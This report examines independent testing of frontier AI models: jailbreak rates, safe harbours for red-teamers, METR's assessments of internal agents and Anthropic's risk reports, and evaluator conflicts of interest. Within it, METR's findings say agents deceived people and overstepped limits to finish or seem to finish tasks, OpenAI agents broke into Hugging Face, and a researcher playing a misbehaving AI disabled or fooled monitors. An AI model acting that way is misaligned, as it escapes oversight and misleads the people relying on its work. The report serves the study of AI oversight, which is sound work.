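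The tracker also measures how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. Individual attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and about a 95% chance against Neon. The rates don't measure whether the help would be useful to someone making a weapon. An expert would have to judge that.

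METR's uninvited tests aimed instead to find out how capable Chinese models were. For its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR used copies of the models hosted by another company. In June 2025, it ran six DeepSeek and Qwen models on 131 tasks, eight times each. The best of them, an updated DeepSeek-R1, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes at 50% reliability, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 64 minutes. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024.

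METR's tests could not establish whether the models were hiding dangerous abilities. METR spent only about one working day per model trying to draw out its abilities, and acknowledged that its method would not reliably detect sandbagging. It also could not give one Qwen model a larger budget because the connection to the hosting service was unreliable.

With the public weights, METR could have tested the models more deeply by fine-tuning them and studying their internal activity, which few invited testers can do with an unreleased American model. But the weights don't include the training records, and an uninvited tester can't interview the developer's staff.

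### Legal risks for uninvited testers

Most leading American models are available only through an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of the research that uncovers their faults, including jailbreaks. The terms are meant to stop criminals, but they apply to researchers too. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who investigated whether its image generator was plagiarising existing work.

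Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get round certain technical protections. It is unclear how far these laws apply to attacks on AI models. Longpre and colleagues report that this uncertainty leads researchers to choose safer topics or to share findings only with friends. They based this on informal conversations with colleagues, which could not include people who had avoided the subject altogether.

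Under one proposal, companies would make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is that a company would not sue a researcher who acts in good faith and follows published rules. The researcher would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is that the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that companies couldn't favour friendly ones.

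Longpre and colleagues say a company could still act against criminals who claimed to be researchers, because anyone who broke the rules or the law would lose the protection. The promises would bind only the company, so a researcher could still face criminal charges, for instance for generating illegal images.

None of the seven developers surveyed in early 2024 offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the exact scope remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. The jailbreak bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered since then invite attacks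 on particular safeguards, but do not protect researchers looking for other kinds of flaws.

In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers proposed a system for disclosing flaws in AI models, with standard report forms and a way to send each report to every developer affected by the flaw. Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company that makes the software, but a jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on models from several others.

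In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). It builds on a similar 2022 text that many companies use for ordinary software. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne had also pressed the US Justice Department to explain how its policy against charging people for good-faith security research applies to AI. HackerOne's safe harbour concerns companies, and it protects people who test a company's models only if that company has adopted it.

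## What happened when companies let evaluators inside?

In February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable AI models their staff were using. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside the companies could escape human control. A tester with a customer's account can't answer that question, because the public may never see those agents and only the company knows what it lets them do.

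METR later got much deeper access to one of the four companies, Anthropic. Its staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October, and in October Anthropic announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. The terms differed between engagements and affected what METR could find out and how much of it the public could read.

### A pilot with four companies

The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company supplied its strongest internal model or models, along with the models' unedited written reasoning. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the models were improving. METR assessed the companies and their internal use of AI, not a particular product before its launch.

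According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make it very hard to find and shut down.

Some of the evidence came from METR's tests, which included six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required stealth or strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished.

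Other evidence could only have come from the companies. They told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. They also described how their models were built, and METR's *Progress Report* concludes that none of the companies' best models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. An outsider without the design information would have had to guess whether they could. The finding is reassuring because monitors can read an agent's plans if it has to write them down.

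METR also drew on a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks current models would find this very hard. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning.

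### From private reports to a public one

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about all four. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft and made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct or add information. None of the companies had a right to approve the public report, although under some earlier agreements METR had needed a company's approval before publishing an evaluation.

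The companies still had considerable control. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn before the public learned anything from it. METR named four participants, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left.

Companies could also remove non-public information or ask METR to present it anonymously. METR promised to tell readers about a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were cut without a note in the text.

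METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced the terms it accepted, the design of the pilot, and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

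Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. The reluctance to dispute redactions is more worrying because it affects the evidence that readers need to check METR's reasoning. METR also avoided comparisons, so although it found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, readers get little help in working out which company's was the weakest. METR stands by its conclusions, though it says that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

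The report came out on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the findings may already have been less reassuring by publication. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) again reviewed an unredacted report, this one on Claude Opus 4.6.

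The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

One problem was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even without such mistakes, small surveys leave a lot of room for error. For example, if 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not do their job, as many as 18% of their colleagues might still disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

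METR also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation of research. An AI that only helps people do research much faster could also contribute to a catastrophe, and might arrive sooner.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A reviewer that ran no tests of its own would have had less reason to agree.

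METR published two versions of this review. One assessed the report as METR received it, and the other anticipated the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommended the first to readers, which kept the original faults on record. But Anthropic had based much of its case on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and survey results, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether the company was right to withhold them.

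Two more reviews followed in the autumn, both of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first, dated 20 October on METR's *Updates* page, concerned the risk that a model might pursue aims of its own in high-stakes settings. METR appears to have worked from the risk report alone, and Anthropic appears to have had a veto over publication. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

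If Anthropic did have a veto, it let some harsh criticism through. But when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so they can't tell whether it blocked others.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* appeared on 5 November 2026. METR wrote it as part of its eleven-week assessment, with access to a private version of the risk report and a large amount of internal data.

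| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's control | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | The February report, extra non-public material and METR's own tests | Anthropic chose the extra material | Risk very low, but the report did not adequately support this |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Apparently the August report alone, including some examples cut from the public version | Apparently a veto over publication | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
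| 5 November 2026, automated research | The private August report, extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in all three reviews, so deeper access did not lead METR to reject the company's main conclusion. The reviews also covered different subjects and models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of access.

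One detail of the November review shows its effect more clearly. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has reached twice its normal rate. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

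METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement said "less than two", which was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer who saw only the public version could not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The full assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on the same day as the November review. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly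 to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR access to records that companies normally guard closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of them: data on both main stages of training, the computing power devoted to each area, benchmark scores of internal models, and Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would perform.

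METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

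METR also repeated the calculation with models from all developers and got only 1.4. It suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

To judge whether the company was near its threshold, METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80%. If progress has doubled and other causes account for a fifth of the increase, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and benchmark scores alone could not have settled the question. Interviews and internal records are better evidence, although they depend on what staff believe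 and what the company chose to record.

News coverage dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the Associated Press story and said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended ones, and a model could improve faster on one kind of task than the other.

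METR did not have these terms in all its work for Anthropic, even during the same weeks, so its reports can deserve quite different amounts of trust. On 1 September it published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR had tested the model for 10 business days through an ordinary programming interface with visible reasoning, and it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the summary that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

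### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR was free to state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR could tell readers that the company had used its right to redact and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from speeding up further. Anyone forecasting the next year of AI would want to see that analysis.

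Anthropic's reason is plausible. Figures on how the company divides its computing power between kinds of training would help a competitor. Publishing them could also speed up the whole industry, which is the danger METR was investigating. But the same figures would help readers judge whether METR was right, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping them secret whether or not publishing them is dangerous.

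Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment couldn't have happened without them. He takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published benchmark scores. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. A reader can't tell how another expert would have interpreted it.

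Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised this kind of problem before the assessment came out. Writing in her own name in September, she argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that a model has learned to do well on the benchmark. Cotra contends that people can't develop safety standards in such a young field if they have to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

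Private access can still be useful even if her argument is right. METR learned from a private document that Anthropic's estimate was close to 2, and it could tell the public because the finding took only a sentence to state. It could not share evidence that took pages of confidential figures to explain, and other researchers would have to study that kind of evidence to improve METR's methods.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

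Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, and on 15 October it said it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, put the METR team at six people.

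Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators should be able to watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to employees. They should also be able to check whether the company is keeping its safety promises, and to report incidents. A tester who arrives two weeks before a release sees almost none of this. An embedded evaluator might learn in March of a staff dispute about a model due out in June, while the dispute could still change the outcome.

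Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads Accenture's part of the work, which includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Their combined spending would average at least $400 million a year, several times the annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but would prefer pooled or government funding.

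SecureBio also works with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models and no shares in the developer they assess.

METR publishes the results of its own risk assessments, and Boero reports that Anthropic can't veto them. But the public won't see everything METR sees. Anthropic says it can't publish safety information that would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It wants evaluators to examine this material privately and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. The November assessment, which METR was finishing when Anthropic made the announcement, showed how much a company can withhold even without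 a veto.

Accenture's terms were less settled. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that many details were still open and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, an evaluator who is refused a document can't point to a rule the company has broken.

### What the other companies have done

Leaders of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also endorsed embedding in September. OpenAI has gone furthest of the five in practice, with the embedded pilot that four outside organisations began in November. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR has separately published a brief investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face.

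Google and Meta, which had already opened internal models to METR in the spring pilot, have since agreed to hire outside auditors. On 3 December the White House said that they and four other companies, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent company of xAI), would do so by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Microsoft is not among the six. Outside auditors need not be embedded, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that visits for a few weeks and reads the documents it is given.

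METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It does not list Microsoft or xAI, though they may work with other evaluators.

### How much assurance this provides

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that can be used to compare these arrangements. The spring pilot best fits AAL-1, the lowest level, because it lasted about as long as an AAL-1 audit and METR relied heavily on what the companies told it. Its scope was broader, though, since METR looked at internal models and how companies used them, while an AAL-1 auditor may examine a single system. At any level, it is hard to hold a company to account if it can leave without public notice.

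The October review also belongs at AAL-1 if METR relied only on the risk report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find gaps in its argument but is unlikely to discover that the company left something out.

The November assessment came closer to AAL-2 because METR had the time, the computing records and the interviews. But METR used them mainly to answer one question, and an AAL-2 audit would also cover matters such as security and the company's other safety claims. The eleven-week assessment therefore supports much stronger conclusions about the pace of research at Anthropic than about Anthropic's overall safety.

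Embedding evaluators in companies could eventually lead to AAL-3, but that level requires the authority to examine anything, and an employee's access may fall short of that. Large companies routinely keep some projects from most of their staff, so an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's permissions could be shut out of them too. AAL-3 also involves searching for hidden training runs, which takes more than access to the office and permission to ask questions.

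## Can testers be independent of the companies they test?

An evaluator who works inside a company sees more than an ordinary tester, but also has more reason to stay on good terms with the people there. Testers can have ties to a company even if it doesn't pay them. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models, and some of its staff have close friends at those companies.

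### Fees, gifts and investments

A tester that depends on fees from developers wants their repeat business. SecureBio, the non-profit that tests for biological risks, asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others. It discloses which arrangement applied and refuses any funding that depends on the results. Refusing such funding removes the most obvious incentive to report favourable results, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire another tester next time.

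Undisclosed payments are worse than disclosed ones, because readers can't take them into account. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept private. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch mentioned neither fact at first. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Other models had scored below 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

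Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. It said its contract had barred earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and the computing budget and problem set may have differed too.

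Donations can create a weaker form of the same tie. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit received no money from AI developers themselves in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce would have to replace more than a third of its income if these donors stopped giving. People who work for a developer also often own shares in it, so a damaging report could cost them money. But they may still want their employers to face tougher scrutiny, as Miles Brundage argued about the AI company employees who gave money to AVERI, the institute he founded to promote audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

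In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes an indirect financial link between AI companies and their testers. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support groups evaluating those companies. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. He does not show that any donor has changed a finding, and his argument is mainly about whether the public can trust the testers. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, the test is similarly whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

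A tester may also have other business with a developer or its rival. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Goodfire, one of the outside organisations in OpenAI's embedded pilot, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire has a shareholder that could gain from a bad report on OpenAI. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

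Free computing is harder to avoid. A tester can't run a closed model without the developer's cooperation, and a small group that paid full price would run fewer trials. Anthropic, for example, supplied METR with tokens for an eleven-week assessment. Credits for a tester's other research are more like a gift, and a group could come to rely on them. Transluce accepts credits for evaluations and related research, and promises to disclose them.

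### Access and jobs

A tester's wish for future access is probably its hardest tie to a company to document, because a tester who softens its wording to be invited back has no reason to record that. METR came closest to documenting this when it acknowledged that its need for good relationships had influenced the four-company pilot.

Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all, partly because it is too small and partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Companies can do the same in any voluntary arrangement. A company that publicly expelled a well-known evaluator would at least face awkward questions, which is some protection, but one that chose another evaluator for its next model might not.

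Staff move between testers and the companies they test. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time of the autumn assessment, according to METR disclosures that Bak-Coleman cites. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's spring report, which covered OpenAI. OpenAI credited a researcher who had advised it on the risks of AI persuasion as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

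People with this background know where to look for problems, and testers would struggle to find enough qualified staff without them. But a job offer from a developer may be worth far more to an evaluator than any fee is to the evaluator's employer. Kahn notes that developers often lure away the few people who could audit them with lucrative offers.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Many evaluators belong to the same small community. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, also advised Transluce at its founding and co-founded the AI Underwriting Company. That company, an insurer, donated to AVERI. Much of the community's money has come from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Part of the movement regards advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

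These connections became a political issue in September 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to the movement and to the companies they would oversee. Some White House officials and AI executives also considered the existing groups too close to the leading companies.

One complaint about the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was that a lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Companies and safety officials also said that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers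 are well suited to evaluate what models can do.

These replies deal with money and timing but not personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

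The two accusations imply opposite biases, since someone convinced that AI may cause a catastrophe could exaggerate a danger and a friend of Anthropic's staff could play it down. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports don't fit either accusation well, because METR has agreed that the risks were low but sharply criticised some of the company's evidence. A shared outlook may have more influence on what testers choose to study. If testers and developers both worry most about rogue agents and biological weapons, they may neglect the same everyday harms, and disclosing a friendship would not correct that.

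### What an experiment with pollution auditors found

Good evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. The state required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year, and each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor.

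The experiment covered 473 factories, and the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then did back-checks, returning to a sample of the factories to measure the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

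Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more accurately under the new ones.

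The factories' average emissions also fell under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, a factory in the middle of the old ranking that improved this much would become cleaner than about 58% of the factories in that ranking. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the back-checks. It does show that the same firms can report quite differently when their incentives change, so a testing firm's reputation for integrity is not enough reason to let developers choose and pay it.

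Back-checks could carry over to AI fairly easily. Suppose a tester reports 50 results and 5 of them are wrong. A second team that repeats 10 of the 50, picked at random, has a 69% chance of including at least one wrong result. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and, because a model's answers vary, enough trials to distinguish a false report from chance.

Randomly assigning testers to AI developers would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, whereas there are about nine leading AI developers, and perhaps only two or three groups can test for a particular danger. If one of those groups has an investment from a developer's rival and another has just hired from the developer, at most one group without a conflict of interest remains.

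AI testers also have no direct measurement of the most serious risks comparable to a pollution reading from a factory chimney. A back-check might prove that a test score was wrong without settling whether METR was right to call a risk low. The factories in Gujarat had to accept an audit, but most AI developers can still decide what a tester sees, so even an honest tester paid by a central body would miss a model that the company never mentioned.

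Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI evaluators, so the extent of any bias in their reports is unknown.

### What the remedies cost

METR refuses payment from developers, so they cannot reward a favourable report with a larger contract. But it has to raise donations instead, and it lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. A commercial firm could not copy the policy and stay in business. Refusing fees also does not remove the influence developers can have on testers through access, job offers or friendships.

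Companies could also pool their funding for testing. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund to which all frontier developers would contribute, starting with money from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The developers could afford this. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation, more than twice what the Institute for Progress thinks a properly equipped American testing centre would need.

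If companies paid testers through a shared fund, no single company could punish a tester by withdrawing its fee. But the companies would still supply the money, and if they also chose the fund's managers, testers might avoid findings that embarrassed the whole industry. Managers from outside the industry and a compulsory levy would make the fund more independent, though the levy would require a law.

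Public funding means that testers do not depend on developers for money, but the government may also want a particular result, either to promote a national industry or to restrict a foreign one. The recent upheaval at the American centre shows that political influence is a practical concern.

A regulator could also assign testers, whether or not it paid them, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. The regulator would need the power to overrule a company's objections and enough expertise to match the tester to the risk. If several testers took turns, it would also have to protect the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder measure, standard terms of engagement, which would stop a company from choosing whichever tester accepts the weakest contract.

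They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A one-year wait, for example, would make it harder for an auditor to give a developer a favorable report in exchange for a job. But it would also keep people from testing the company they know best while their knowledge is fresh. If 12 people could test a certain safeguard and 4 of them had left the developer within the past year, the rule would exclude a third of the available testers.

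Accreditation, or formal recognition of testers, would help buyers who can't judge a tester's competence and impartiality themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose graded certificates with endorsements for specialities. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, which it describes in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

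An accrediting body needs criteria, though, and experts still disagree about how to measure the most serious risks. If the body fixed its criteria too early, testers might keep using outdated methods to retain their certificates. A long and expensive application could also favour large firms over the small groups that developed many of the tests.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke a tester's accreditation. Such a body could also organise back-checks.

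An overseer can also fail, as the accounting board did when some of its employees leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, where they had taken or wanted jobs. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and other misconduct. An AI overseer would probably recruit from the same small community as testers and developers do, so it would need strict rules for its own staff.

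Pooled payment and back-checks look like the best remedies to try first, because they can work even with few testers. Assigning testers to companies and requiring long cooling-off periods will become more practical as the profession grows.

### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations, including SecureBio. On 18 September 2026, after several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, it published an open letter on the terms they should offer. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several evaluation groups. The letter sets five conditions:

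1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them reveal where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
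3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak promptly and freely to the company's board and to publish their evidence. A company may redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that they can count on after such a conclusion.
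5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, such as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. This includes private conversations with staff, but companies may protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's general standard for outside evaluations, as an example of suitable terms. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, discloses the conflicts relevant to each evaluation, and confirms that the developer had no organisational or financial control over it. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

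SecureBio's principles show how an evaluator applies the rest of the standard. SecureBio requests a version of the model without safety filters and reports if its access was too limited. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no right to remove a result just because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

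Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in the AEF-1 standard. On employment, its checklist covers only jobs that members of the evaluation team hold with the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It leaves out a job that ended last month, earlier consulting work and pending offers. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor holds in it. He adds that the standard can't address evaluators' fear of losing future access.

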